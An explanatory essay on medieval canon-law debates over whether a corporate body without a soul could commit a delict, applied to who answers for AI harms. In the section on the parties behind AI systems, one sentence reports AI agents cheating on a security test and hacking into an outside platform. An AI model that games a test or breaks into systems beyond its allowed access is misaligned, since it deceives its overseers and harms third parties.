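# Persona ficta and AI liability: whether a system without a soul can commit a tort, and who answers for the harm it does

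## The question and the legal ideas it depends on

A persona ficta, Latin for "fictional person", is a body that the law treats as one person although it is not a human being. Medieval canon lawyers, the jurists of the Catholic Church, applied the idea to monasteries and cathedral chapters, and modern lawyers apply something close to it to companies and states. Monks took a vow of personal poverty, yet they needed housing and land. If the monastery counts as a person, it can own these things and go on owning them after the monks who live there die.

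A legal person that can own a mill can presumably also flood a neighbour's field with it, so the usual account adds a second rule. Under this rule, a monastery could not be guilty of a delict, the Roman and canon law word for a wrong that creates liability, because guilt belongs to souls and a monastery had none. The abbot and the monks did have souls. They could be careless or wicked, and the Church could excommunicate them, so liability fell on them and not on the monastery. Popular versions often trace the doctrine to Pope Innocent IV, but his own texts are less clear-cut. The next two sections test the account.

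Like the monastery in this story, an AI system has no soul that a plaintiff can point to. If the old rule is sound, the system cannot commit a wrong, and the plaintiff has to sue the people behind it. If the rule is unsound, or if the canon lawyers never held it in this form, that conclusion about AI needs a different argument.

### Tort, delict and negligence

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can claim compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* contrasts tort law with contract law and criminal law. People normally take on contractual duties by agreeing to them, but tort duties apply even between strangers, so a driver owes care to a pedestrian she has never met. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for prison or a fine. In a tort case,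 the injured person sues, must show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and usually receives money if they win.

Delict is the nearest equivalent of tort in legal systems that descend from Roman law, but its meaning varies. In Scotland a delict is a civil wrong, much like a tort, while in the Catholic Church's present canon law it is a crime. The sentence "a monastery cannot commit a delict" can therefore mean that nobody may punish the monastery, or that nobody may make it pay for a loss. A legal system could grant one of these immunities without the other.

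Negligence is the tort that produces the most litigation today. It consists in failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take, and so causing harm to someone to whom one owed care. LibreTexts' *Negligence*, a chapter from an online law textbook, breaks this into four elements, and the claimant must establish all of them:

- **Duty:** the defendant had a legal obligation to act with reasonable care.
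- **Breach:** the defendant fell short of that standard.
- **Causation:** the breach brought about the harm.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law recognises.

Courts differ on how many elements negligence has. The UBC Wiki, a teaching site of the University of British Columbia, reports lists of two to five, and some scholars prefer five because "causation" covers two separate tests. An example from LibreTexts shows the difference between those tests. David's car veers and hits Sarah, and an ambulance sets off with her to hospital. On the way, Kevin, who has neglected his faulty brakes for years because he was short of money, crashes into the ambulance, and Sarah dies from the second collision. David is a factual cause of her death, since without him she would not have been in the ambulance. Whether he is also its legal cause depends on whether a death of this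 kind is too remote from what he did, so a claimant can meet the factual test and still lose.

Courts use several standards to decide whether a defendant breached a duty of care. If the defendant violated a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to an article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security. Ignoring an industry's safety standards also counts heavily against a defendant. The underlying general standard is how a reasonable person would have acted. Lawyers call this standard objective because it takes no account of whether the defendant was capable of doing better.

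The leading case concerned a farmer who was warned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the risk but made it worse, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities and still held him liable. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., the American jurist whose 1881 book *The Common Law* set the terms for much later theory, concluded from the case that negligence is less of a moral idea than it sounds. A man born clumsy may have his defects allowed for "in the courts of heaven", Holmes wrote, but his slips trouble his neighbours just as much. On this view, a court that finds negligence judges only conduct and makes no finding about the soul. Other theorists think Holmes gave up too much of the moral content, and this unresolved dispute bears directly on whether something without a mind could ever be negligent.

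### Liability for others and liability without fault

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else. If a delivery driver negligently runs a red light and injures a cyclist, the driver's employer will normally have to pay as well, even though the employer did nothing careless. Attribution is a legal rule that counts one person's act or state of mind as another's, so that what a manager knew, for instance, becomes what the company knew. Attribution makes the wrong the company's own, whereas vicarious liability makes the company pay for a wrong that is still the driver's. Vicarious liability therefore requires a wrongdoer other than the employer, which is a problem when the "employee" is a piece of software.

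Strict liability does not require a wrongdoer. The defendant pays for the harm even after taking all due care to prevent it. The Lawfare article's example is abnormally dangerous activity, such as keeping wild animals. A tiger's owner must pay for a mauling even if the cage was good. Some scholars argue that negligence law rose in part because legislators wanted to shield businesses from a stricter standard, according to CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a chapter of a law-school textbook.

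Product liability is the liability of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defective product. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes it as a mixture of tort and contract law. An injured buyer may argue that the maker was negligent, or that the product fell short of the quality the seller expressly or implicitly warranted. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sees an advantage for AI cases because the inquiry focuses more on defects in the product than on the developer's practices, which are often opaque. A claimant may find it easier to test a system than to reconstruct its engineers' reasoning. This is an advantage only if the system counts as a product and someone can say what would make it defective.

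### Legal personhood

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights or duties in law. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) distinguishes the two established kinds of legal person: natural persons, who are human beings, and artificial persons, such as limited companies and states. Neither status is the same as being a moral agent, someone who can weigh moral reasons and act on them. A company can own a warehouse, for example, whether or not it is a moral agent.

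Being a legal person is also different from being legally responsible. Kurki calls a sane adult an active legal person, who decides about her own affairs and answers for what she does. A baby is a passive legal person. It has rights, which other people administer, but nobody holds it responsible for breaking a vase. The law has also held people responsible while denying them personhood. In the American South before the Civil War, it treated slaves as property, yet the state could prosecute them for crimes. So classifying a thing as a legal person or as property does not by itself settle whether it can commit a tort.

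An artificial person is ordinarily a group of humans that the law treats as one person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes fictional persons, which can hold rights and duties, from objects, which cannot. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, observes that since the medieval guilds and church bodies, legal personality has served to give enterprises continuity and to limit risk. The law currently treats AI systems as objects, although some writers have proposed treating them as fictional persons.

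### Blame, deterrence and compensation

A liability rule can serve any of three purposes. It can assign blame for wrongdoing, deter harm by giving people a reason to take precautions, or compensate the person who was hurt.

An ordinary negligence case combines blame, compensation and deterrence: the careless driver loses in court, pays, and drives more carefully next time. But the law can do one of these without the others. Excommunicating an abbot blames him, and may well deter the next one, but it does nothing for the neighbour whose field is under water. A fine can deter a company, but the money goes to the state rather than to the people the company harmed. New Zealand replaced negligence claims for personal injury with a general public insurance scheme, so an injured person there can receive money without proving that someone was at fault.

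Holmes thought tort law was a poor way to compensate victims. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises his complaint, litigation is expensive and compensates only victims whose injurer is a wrongdoer with money. A defendant with too little money to pay the damages is judgment-proof, and winning a case against one is worth very little. Holmes preferred that people insure themselves against injury. He thought the purpose of tort law was to hold people responsible for the damage they cause and to deter them from creating dangers.

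The economists who followed him took up deterrence. They start from the premise that a society that permits cars has accepted some road deaths, a choice the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "Decision for Accidents". The society must still decide how much safety is worth paying for. The economists treat liability as an incentive, so it matters less to them whether the person who pays deserves blame than whether that person could have prevented the accident cheaply. Philosophers who put responsibility at the centre of tort law find this an odd way to describe one person injuring another.

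The monastery's lack of a soul bears most directly on whether it can be blamed. Deterrence requires somebody who can respond to a threat, which the monks could do, and compensation requires only money.

### The parties behind an AI system

At least three parties may be involved when an AI system does harm. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system. The operator, which EU law calls the deployer, is the organisation that puts it to use. The user is the person who gives the system a task or relies on its answer. One organisation can hold more than one role, as when a developer runs its own chatbot for the public.

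In 2024, New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot to advise people on starting and running a business. It told users that an employer could lawfully take a cut of workers' tips, or fire an employee for reporting sexual harassment. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, points out that nobody at City Hall had written code instructing it to give those answers. Cases like this prompt talk of a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be blamed for a harm because none foresaw or controlled what the machine did. Even then, someone can still be required to compensate the victim. Three Harvard researchers whose work Farrar describes, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, think that the agency or company behind a chatbot of this sort remains responsible for correcting its mistakes and compensating anyone it harms. They think responsibility is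 harder to assign when thousands of developers have copied and modified a freely available model, since no single organisation maintains or deploys every version.

MyCity only gave advice, which a person still had to act on, whereas AI agents carry out tasks themselves. OpenAI's Dots, unveiled in September 2026, each have their own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. They keep working after the user closes the chat, though they ask for approval before sensitive actions, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that by December OpenAI was offering them to more of its subscribers.

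Hospitals use agents too. The Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina locations. In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, as Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. That figure doesn't measure how often the agent makes mistakes with callers.

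Delegation can go several layers down. Weinstock describes an agent that takes a task from a human and distributes the work across thousands of specialised subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided each step. Agents also don't always stay within the task. Farrar writes that in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, to the surprise of their developers.

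### The clinic case

An invented example makes the liability rules easier to compare. A clinic runs an AI agent built on a developer's model. The agent sorts 2,000 urgent patient messages a year and misreads 1 in 2,000. One misreading in four causes a loss of $400,000. Human review of the agent's sorting would cost the clinic $60,000 a year.

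## What medieval canon lawyers said about wrongdoing by a corporate body

Canon lawyers of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries disagreed about whether a monastery could do wrong, and much of the disagreement concerned a Roman text about towns. The text is Digest 4.3.15.1, from the collection of extracts from Roman jurists that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. In it, the jurist Ulpian asks whether the victim of a fraud can sue the people of a town as a body. He thinks the victim cannot sue them for a fraud of their own, because he does not see how townsmen as a body could commit one. If the men who run the town's affairs have cheated someone and the townsmen have gained by it, he would let the victim sue the townsmen for the gain. For fraud by the town councillors, the victim can sue the councillors themselves.

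Another passage from Ulpian, Digest 4.2.9.1, supported the opposite view. Roman law let people undo a transaction they had entered under threat. The praetor, the magistrate who granted this remedy, had not specified who must have made the threat. Ulpian concluded that the remedy applied whether the threat came from a single person, a people, a town council or some other association. If a town can make threats, it is hard to see why it could not also commit fraud.

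The medieval lawyers' general word for a corporate body was universitas, which covered towns, cathedral chapters, monasteries and even kingdoms. They did not always separate the body from the people in it. Viejo-Ximénez (2022), in *La tradición canónica sobre la responsabilidad penal de universitates y collegia*, suggests this was because their main worry when discussing corporate crime was that innocent members would suffer with the guilty ones.

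### Johannes Teutonicus's case against corporate guilt

Around 1215 Johannes Teutonicus, who taught at Bologna, wrote what became the standard commentary on Gratian's *Decretum*, the twelfth-century textbook of church law. One of Gratian's texts, a letter that medieval readers attributed to an early pope, compares a diocese to a wife and its bishop to her husband. According to the letter, a church commits adultery if it takes a new bishop while the old one is alive. Johannes concluded in a marginal note that a church can commit a delict (a legal wrong), and so can a *universitas* (a corporate body). He then pointed out that this contradicted the Roman jurist Ulpian.

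Johannes did not resolve the contradiction before turning to excommunication, the penalty that cuts a person off from the sacraments and from the company of the faithful. He thought that excommunicating a church or a city led to an absurdity. Suppose a bishop excommunicates a cathedral chapter after all its canons have joined in some wrong. Over the next forty years the canons die and others replace them, but the chapter is still the same chapter. Unless the old canons asked for absolution, the sentence still stands, and it now falls on men who had nothing to do with the offence. Johannes therefore proposed excommunicating the leading members but not the church.

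This argument relies on what makes a persona ficta useful, which is that it remains the same body when its members change. A monastery keeps its mill when the monks die because it is still the same monastery, so it would keep their sentence too. Elsewhere Johannes cited the Roman jurist Alfenus, who had argued that a legion remains the same legion when its soldiers change, and a ship the same ship when its planks change. Johannes doubted the view, held by some, that children born in an excommunicated city would escape the sentence, because it was still the city that the bishop had sentenced.

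His other main argument concerned court procedure. A church council at Toledo in 633 had barred certain slaves whom a church had freed from accusing it. Johannes saw a difficulty, since the ban presumably implied that somebody else could accuse a church. He replied with Ulpian's question about fraud, and with a text in which the jurist Paulus said that townsmen cannot possess anything by themselves, since they cannot all consent. He added that a universitas has to defend itself through a representative, but criminal courts required the accused to answer in person, so nobody could prosecute a universitas for a crime.

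Johannes proposed that by "accuse" the council meant "sue", so that the text dealt only with civil claims. Alternatively, he suggested, the council might have had in mind a bishop who had committed a crime on the advice of his church. He did allow one exception, or something close to one, which was that church authorities could open an inquiry into a universitas on their own initiative. For this he cited *Veniens ad nos*, a papal letter about a monastery that had charged a man for admission. Much of the argument was second-hand, since most of these points already appear in an earlier set of notes attributed to another canonist, Laurentius Hispanus.

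None of this shows that a corporate body cannot do wrong. The argument about dead canons concerns the fairness of one penalty, and the argument about representatives depends on a rule of procedure that a legislator could change. Viejo-Ximénez similarly objects that a church might be guilty even if excommunication is the wrong way to punish it, and that the medieval Church had other penalties. He also thinks Johannes undermined his own position by allowing civil claims, because a civil claim for a delict presupposes a wrongful act by the group. That goes a little too far, since a monastery could in principle pay for a delict that remained the abbot's.

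### Rare, not impossible

Bernardus Compostellanus Antiquus, who also taught at Bologna and died in 1217, disagreed with Johannes in a note of a few lines. He believed that a universitas could commit fraud, and could therefore be accused of it, unless its members were infants or people in a similar position. He read Ulpian as if the text included the word "easily", so that townsmen cannot *easily* commit fraud. He added that anyone could see how often chapters and city councils were accused and even excommunicated.

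Slipping a convenient adverb into an ancient authority looks like cheating. But Bernardus had borrowed it from the specialists in Roman law, who had an argument for it. Accursius, who compiled the standard commentary on the Digest, set the argument out at some length:

1. Townsmen cannot easily commit fraud, because a large group of people cannot easily agree on anything.
2. They can still agree with some difficulty, "once the bell has rung". The bell was the signal that summoned members to a meeting.
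3. When the council has met in this way, the law treats what it does as something that everyone has done. The authority here was Digest 50.17.160.1, under which the public act of the majority counts as the act of all.
4. Towns already do other things by this method. They elect magistrates and take possession of land, and Ulpian himself thought that they could make threats.

Accursius concluded that Ulpian's question means that corporate fraud is rare, not impossible. He compared it to the biblical question "if a priest sins, who will pray for him?", which need not mean that nobody can.

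In an invented case, the dean of a chapter summons all twelve canons in the usual way, and seven vote to forge a deed to a neighbour's field. On Accursius's view, which in modern terms is a rule of attribution, the chapter as a whole has committed the fraud, even though five canons voted against it. If three canons forge the same deed over dinner without calling a meeting, the fraud is theirs alone.

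In his note on the threats passage, Accursius considered several ways to avoid the conclusion that a corporate body can make threats. Perhaps a slave belonging to the town had made them, or perhaps the wrongdoers were the people in charge. He thought it better to say that the universitas itself commits both fraud and duress.

Some time after 1234, Bartholomew of Brescia revised Johannes's commentary on Gratian and included Bernardus's reply. He probably also wrote the further note that a delict by the leaders of a universitas counts as everyone's. Printers then copied Johannes's denial, the reply and the note together into most editions of Gratian, including the official one that Pope Gregory XIII commissioned in the sixteenth century. For this reason Viejo-Ximénez takes the mainstream canonical position to be that corporate crime is unusual but possible.

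### Innocent IV's fictional person

Sinibaldo Fieschi was a canon lawyer who became Pope Innocent IV in 1243. As pope, he completed a large commentary on the decretals, the papal letters that decided points of law. In it he considered whether every member of a college of clergy must swear when the college has to take an oath in a lawsuit. He held that one person could swear for all of them, because in corporate matters the law imagines the college as a person. Giancarlo Anello, writing in the Italian journal Diacronìa (2022), reads this as a legal technique for solving a practical problem. Innocent did not think a college was a human individual, and this fiction did not commit him to treating it as one for every purpose.

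Innocent discusses wrongdoing in his comment on *Dilectus filius*, a decretal of 1201 cited as X 5.3.30. He holds that nobody can accuse or punish a universitas, only the people who committed the offence. But he also holds that a claimant can bring a civil action against a universitas, and that a court can punish it with a fine, for the delicts of its rulers.

The two halves seem to contradict each other, since both contain the Latin verb for "punish". A classification from the same period helps to explain this. Raymond of Peñafort, who compiled the Church's official collection of decretals in 1234, divided its penalties into spiritual, bodily and monetary ones, and described the last group as repairing the damage that an offence had caused. A monetary penalty could therefore serve the same purpose as damages do now. On this reading, Innocent held that a monastery could properly face a claim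 for payment but not criminal punishment.

Suppose that an abbot orders his servants to break a neighbour's dam. The Church may excommunicate the abbot. The neighbour may sue the monastery, which has the land and the money, and the monastery has to pay even though the abbot committed the delict. The nearest modern equivalent is vicarious liability. The popular account repeats Innocent's point that a corporate body cannot be excommunicated but omits his point that it can be made to pay, and so mistakes a limit on the Church's power to punish for a limit on whom a victim could sue.

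Innocent's comment on excommunication fits the popular account better. There he wrote that a universitas cannot commit a delict, because words such as "chapter", "people" and "tribe" are names in law and not the names of persons. He evidently meant this, and it is consistent with his comment on *Dilectus filius* if the body never commits the delict itself and only pays for delicts that its rulers commit. So Innocent did disagree with Bernardus and Accursius about whether a corporate body can do wrong, but he did not conclude that it was exempt from paying.

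### The ban of 1246 and the use of interdict

On 21 April 1246, Pope Innocent IV forbade judges to excommunicate a corporate body (*universitas*) or college. Under his decretal *Romana ecclesia*, they could excommunicate only members whose guilt they had established. He reasoned that excommunicating the whole body would endanger souls, because the sentence would sometimes fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

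Innocent explained in his commentary that the universitas remains the same after the delict, even when its members are people who took no part. He thought it would be very unfair to excommunicate them. Johannes had made nearly the same argument about the dead canons.

The worry was some eight centuries old. In 427 a young bishop named Auxilius excommunicated a count and his entire household after a quarrel. Augustine of Hippo wrote to Auxilius that he could find no justification for excommunicating a son for his father's sin, a wife for her husband's or a slave for his master's. He pointed out that a baby born in the house while the sentence lasted could not be baptized, even if it was dying. Gratian included the letter in his textbook, where Johannes and later canon lawyers read it.

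The Church banned the excommunication of groups, but it could still punish them with the interdict, which suspends church services and most sacraments for a place or a community. The historian Peter Clarke traces the interdict's development in a volume edited by Daniels, Jaser and Woelki. Before the late eleventh century, churchmen did not use the word in this sense and did not clearly distinguish the penalty from excommunication. In 1031, for example, a council at Limoges threatened a whole diocese with "public excommunication". The distinction grew sharper during the twelfth and thirteenth centuries as popes used the interdict more often.

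By the mid-thirteenth century the canonists distinguished between two kinds of interdict. A local interdict stopped services in one place, and Innocent IV argued that the laity who lived there could go to church somewhere else unless they had provoked the interdict. A personal interdict applied to the members of a community and followed them wherever they went. Pope Boniface VIII turned these opinions into law in 1298.

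Either kind of interdict could hurt people who had done nothing wrong. In 1176 Pope Alexander III threatened to stop services in the lands of Henry II of England, in a dispute over the French king's children. He made exceptions for the baptism of infants and the last communion of the dying, where refusal might deny someone salvation. In 1208 three bishops proclaimed an interdict over England for Innocent III, because King John would not accept Stephen Langton as archbishop of Canterbury. English parishioners lost their services, though they had chosen neither John nor Langton.

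Johannes ranked the penalties to explain why an interdict on a corporate body was acceptable when excommunicating a chapter was not. He wrote that one person often suffers a bodily penalty or an interdict for another's fault. Excommunication should fall only on the guilty, although some lawyers made an exception for enormous offences, and nobody suffers eternal punishment for what someone else did. Raymond of Peñafort listed six situations in which the Church punished people "without fault but not without cause". These formulas describe the practice better than they justify it. Viejo-Ximénez observes that, in Johannes's account, corporate bodies were not guilty of crimes but the Church could still punish them.

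An interdict was meant to apply pressure more than to assign blame. Early in the twentieth century, the American historian Edward Krehbiel explained that the community was supposed to turn against the ruler whose conduct had provoked the interdict and force him to come to terms. Franz Kober, a nineteenth-century German theologian, admitted that the practice violated religious doctrine and Roman law by punishing the innocent, but defended it, arguing that it kept the peace and nearly always worked. Later historians have been less sure that it worked, and rulers sometimes resisted by persecuting the clergy who observed the interdict.

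Innocent III did more than most popes to make penalties of this kind regular. *Peter the Chanter, Innocent III and Theological Views on Collective Guilt* (2001) finds evidence that he owed his attitude partly to Peter the Chanter, a Paris theologian whom historians have long considered his teacher. A pope could therefore draw on theologians as well as canon lawyers for his views on collective guilt.

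Innocent IV banned one penalty against corporate bodies because of what it might do to innocent members. He left in place another that also fell on innocent members but did less to them, so corporate bodies could still be sanctioned.

### Durand and the missing soul

The phrase about the soul comes from a later writer, the French canon lawyer Guillaume Durand (died 1296), in his large manual of court procedure, the *Speculum iudiciale*. He explained the ban on excommunicating a college or universitas by saying that a universitas has no soul, and that excommunication binds the soul. He concluded that a universitas neither commits delicts nor suffers punishment, and that a sentence of excommunication against it has no effect.

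Durand then added that *Romana ecclesia* itself gives a different reason, so he knew that the soul was not Innocent's explanation. Innocent had worried that the penalty would also fall on the souls of blameless members, while Durand argued that the universitas had no soul to penalize. One can accept either reason without the other.

Durand's reason explains the ban quite well. Excommunication withholds the sacraments from a soul, and a monastery as such has no soul and does not take communion. But a defendant who cannot be given a particular penalty may still have done wrong, as a thief who is too bankrupt to pay a fine is still a thief. Durand therefore needed a further reason to conclude that a universitas cannot commit a delict, and in this passage he offers only a cross-reference to an earlier part of his manual. Even if he was right about delicts, his argument concerns punishment. It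 does not affect the second half of Innocent's comment on *Dilectus filius*, because a claim for payment requires property, which monasteries had.

The narrow part of Durand's argument was still being repeated more than three centuries later. Sayer's *Thesavrvs Casvvm Conscientiæ* (1627), a manual of church penalties and cases of conscience, gave as a heading the rule that an excommunication against a chapter or college is null if it adds nothing about individuals.

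The broad claim that a universitas cannot commit a delict did not become the Church's law, which kept penalties for corporate bodies for more than seven hundred years after Innocent IV. The code of canon law of 1917 still provided for interdicts on communities and for the suspension of colleges of clergy. It also made it an offence for a university or a chapter to appeal to a general council. Some commentators thought that a body without intellect or will could be guilty only in a loose sense, but the provisions stayed in force until the code of 1983 replaced them.

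### How the account became simpler

Most modern English accounts go back to Otto von Gierke, the German legal historian. Gierke credited Innocent with first using *persona ficta* and called him the father of the fiction theory, which holds that a corporation is a person only because the law pretends it is. English readers learned of this view through Frederic William Maitland, the historian of English law, who summarised it in his introduction to *Political Theories of the Middle Age* (1900), his translation of part of Gierke's work.

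Maitland wrote that Innocent had "proclaimed that the corporation could commit neither sin nor delict", but added in the next sentence that Innocent, as a lawyer, could not persuade his fellow lawyers that corporations should never be charged with a crime or a tort. Later retellings tend to omit this qualification. Maitland's summary does not mention that Innocent let claimants sue corporations over their rulers' delicts. Maitland also conceded that no Roman text calls a universitas a persona ficta, or even directly calls it a person.

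Part of the doctrine's severity comes from Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading German scholar of Roman law in the nineteenth century. He taught that a corporation could own property but could not know, intend or do anything, and compared it to a child whose guardian acts for it. Since a corporation could not act, he argued, nobody should charge it with a delict, and punishing it would be absurd and unjust. Savigny believed he was restoring the Roman position after centuries of error. Readers who know Innocent through Savigny's work may wrongly assume that the pope had this whole theory in mind.

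The American philosopher John Dewey made the connection with the soul more prominent. *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926) argued that the law could manage without a theory of what a person really is. Dewey took his medieval material from Gierke, as he acknowledged, and at first kept two explanations apart. In his account, Pope Innocent's reason was that corporate names are names in law, while "other canonists" said that these bodies had neither soul nor body. A few pages later he merged the two, referring to "the fiction theory that a corporation having no soul cannot be guilty of delict".

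Dewey also wrote that the Church was to apply the penalty to every member individually so that it would not lose its effect. That does not match the decretal of 1246, which limited excommunication to members whose guilt was clear. Dewey was careful about Gierke's larger claim that Innocent was the father of the fiction theory. He noted that even if this was not literally true, the claim mattered because Maitland had made it so widely known.

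The same merging still happens in Anello's article in Diacronìa, which explains Innocent's ban by saying that excommunication presupposes a human soul. But in the Latin commentary the article then prints, Innocent's reasons are that corporate names are not names of persons and that later members would suffer unfairly. Neither Latin passage contains the word for "soul".

Catholic textbooks arrived at the simple account separately. Viejo-Ximénez says that Spanish-language commentators on the 1917 code relied on two quotations, the first half of Innocent's comment on *Dilectus filius* and Durand's sentence about the soul. A reader who sees only these quotations will take them for one doctrine with one reason, and will not learn that Innocent's comment continues.

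Historians disagree about how much of Gierke's account is correct. The title of a 1952 article in an Austrian journal of church law, *Innozenz IV., Vater der Fiktionstheorie?*, puts a question mark after his claim that Innocent IV was the father of the fiction theory. In 1955 Stephan Kuttner, a leading historian of medieval canon law, warned that scholars had not always read Innocent's remarks on the persona ficta in context. Eschmann in 1946 and Clarke in 1999 discussed other texts in which Innocent dealt with corporate guilt.

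The Polish canonist Marian Żurowski checked the quotations himself and reported in *Ewolucja pojęcia kary właściwej dla zbiorowości* (1965) that some authors had copied Innocent's word "impossible" from their predecessors and drawn general conclusions from a few citations. He thought the canonists' views on corporate crime, including Innocent's, might turn out to be different when read in their original context.

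This warning has limits, because Innocent did write that a universitas cannot commit a delict, and the surrounding argument in the passage Anello prints supports that denial. Maitland did not invent this position. The stronger objection to the popular account is that Innocent's view was disputed. Accursius and the official commentary on Gratian took the opposite view, and even Innocent let the victim collect.

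Żurowski observed that a medieval canonist could hold that a corporate body was a person only by fiction and still accept that it could commit a delict. The fiction therefore did not settle whether such a body could do wrong, even if Savigny later thought it did. In Żurowski's example, though, the context suggests that the canonist was thinking of members who had acted together. Some of the medieval disagreement may therefore have been about words, with one lawyer calling an act the monastery's delict and another calling the same act the delict of all the monks.

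## Who was punished and who paid when a monastery did wrong

Innocent IV's view that a claimant could sue a monastery over its rulers' delicts drew on an older case about an entrance fee. Sometime between 1159 and 1181, a priest known only as F. asked to join a monastery. The abbot and monks would not admit him unless he paid thirty solidi, or shillings, which they said was the custom of the house. F. gave in, received the habit the next day, and paid ten solidi for the abbot and twenty for the upkeep of the community. He then began to doubt that any custom could make such a fee lawful and went to the bishop of Trent, who referred the matter to Pope Alexander III.

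Charging for admission to the religious life was simony, the offence of trading in spiritual things. Alexander replied with the decretal *Veniens ad nos* (X 5.3.19), in which he told the bishop to investigate the story carefully. If it was true, the bishop was to suspend the abbot and the senior monks, order them to return the money, and advise F. to serve God in another house.

Viejo-Ximénez emphasises that Alexander suspended only the men who had arranged the payment and left the rest of the community alone. According to a marginal note in the official edition of the decretals, the senior monks were punished along with the abbot because he governed by their advice and they should have stopped him. An unknown writer added a sentence to Johannes Teutonicus's discussion of the case, saying that such proceedings are really against individuals and not against the universitas.

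The refund is harder to explain as a purely individual matter. Twenty of the thirty solidi had gone to the community, and the senior monks had taken vows of poverty, so the money almost certainly had to come out of the monastery's funds, whoever received the bishop's order. Innocent seems to have read the case this way, because he cited it as authority for his rule on civil suits.

F.'s claim was easy, though, because he only wanted back a sum that the monastery should never have had. A neighbour whose field the abbot has flooded wants compensation for a loss, even though the monastery may have gained nothing from the flood.

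### Whether a church should lose by its ruler's wrong

One old rule seemed to protect the monastery from the neighbour. Gregory I, pope from 590 to 604, wrote in instructions to an official he was sending to Spain that the church should not suffer a loss because of a person's delict. Gratian quoted the sentence in his textbook while discussing disputes over property. Suppose a bishop occupies a chapel that he believes belongs to his church, before a judge has decided. A North African council of 416 had ruled that bishops who did this lost their case. Gratian took this as a sign that the bishop's church lost its claim too, and then set out the opposing arguments, including Gregory's maxim.

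The maxim makes good sense in a dispute like this. The chapel supports a congregation and its clergy, and will still support them after the bishop dies, so one impatient man should not be able to forfeit it for everyone. Johannes had a similar worry about canons who inherit an excommunication from their predecessors.

But if the maxim also stops victims from collecting, it conflicts with what Innocent held. The two are compatible in F.'s case, because a monastery that returns an unlawful fee loses nothing it was entitled to. The conflict arises with the flooded field, where the loss must fall on either the neighbour or the monks who had no part in the decision, all of them innocent. Gregory's sentence, taken literally, puts the loss on the neighbour.

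Canon lawyers readily accepted that the innocent could lose something, as Raymond of Peñafort's six cases of punishment "without fault but not without cause" show. He listed them in a Latin mnemonic verse, in which poverty, hatred, favour, defect, crime and order "strip persons and places" of their rights. By "crime" he meant the crime of a father or a lord. For this he cited a letter, then thought to be Augustine's, that forbade the clergy to accept offerings from a nobleman called Boniface or anyone in his household until he returned the church property he had seized. Under "order" he cited a text about the sin of a monk or nun.

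These penalties did little for victims. Boniface's servants lost the right to make offerings, and the church he had stolen from received nothing unless the pressure worked. If Raymond's formula justifies making innocent people suffer for someone else's wrong, it arguably also justifies the milder burden of making a monastery's innocent members pay for the damage.

### A general rule about careless harm

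Canon law also had rules for repairing damage. Around 1190 Bernard of Pavia, who taught at Bologna, collected texts on this, mostly from the Book of Exodus. If a man's fire spread into his neighbour's field, he had to pay for the crop. If he carelessly failed to control his ox and it killed another man's ox, he had to compensate the owner. Where these texts and Roman law set different amounts, Bernard recommended the Roman one.

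The official collection of 1234 took over most of Bernard's texts and added three more recent decretals. In the last of these, *Si culpa tua* (X 5.36.9), Pope Gregory IX laid down the general principle that a person had to make good any damage caused by his fault, lack of skill or negligence. He could not plead ignorance if he ought to have known that his act was likely to cause harm. Gregory added that whoever provides the occasion for damage counts as having caused it, unless he did everything he could to prevent it.

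This is close to the modern law of negligence. The standard is what the person should have foreseen, so an abbot who breaks a dam above a neighbour's field cannot defend himself by saying he never thought about the field. The rule also excuses someone who took every precaution, so liability is not strict. But Gregory wrote of "your" fault, and the rule does not settle whether an abbot's fault is also his monastery's.

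In another of the added decretals, Pope Honorius III held the commune of Florence liable for the losses and expenses that the bishop of Fiesole had suffered because of measures taken against him. The papal legate could threaten the city's officials with church penalties if the money did not arrive. As in Innocent's scheme, the corporate body owed the compensation, and the people in charge risked the church penalties.

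According to the standard commentary on this part of the collection, a man hurt in a fight could recover the cost of his treatment and the value of the work he had missed, but nothing for disfigurement, because no one could put a price on a free man's body. Commentators also came to distinguish money paid as a penalty from money paid for damage.

### Why a monk was a poor defendant

Under *Si culpa tua*, a careless monk owed compensation in principle, but he had no property from which to pay it. As long as he kept his vow of poverty, whatever he received went to the monastery.

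Some secular laws went further and treated a monk as dead. Lawyers call this civil death, in which a living person loses the capacity to own property, make contracts or go to court. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that a man who became a professed monk was "absolutely dead in law". If he had not made a will before taking his vows, his property passed as though he had died without one. The *Sachsenspiegel*, a thirteenth-century German lawbook, had a similar rule. Prussia's code of the 1790s treated monks and nuns as deceased for all worldly business, and Germany did not completely abolish civil death until its civil code took effect in 1900.

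The Church's own law did not regard a monk as dead. It treated the monastery as his successor, so his property went to the monastery rather than to his relatives. This could matter a great deal to someone the monk had injured, because his former wealth stayed with the monastery instead of passing to people who had no connection with his life there. But the victim could reach that wealth only by suing the monastery. Suing the monk was pointless and sometimes impossible. As late as 1892, a Frankfurt court held that a monk could neither sue nor be sued, even though the law it was applying did not count him as dead.

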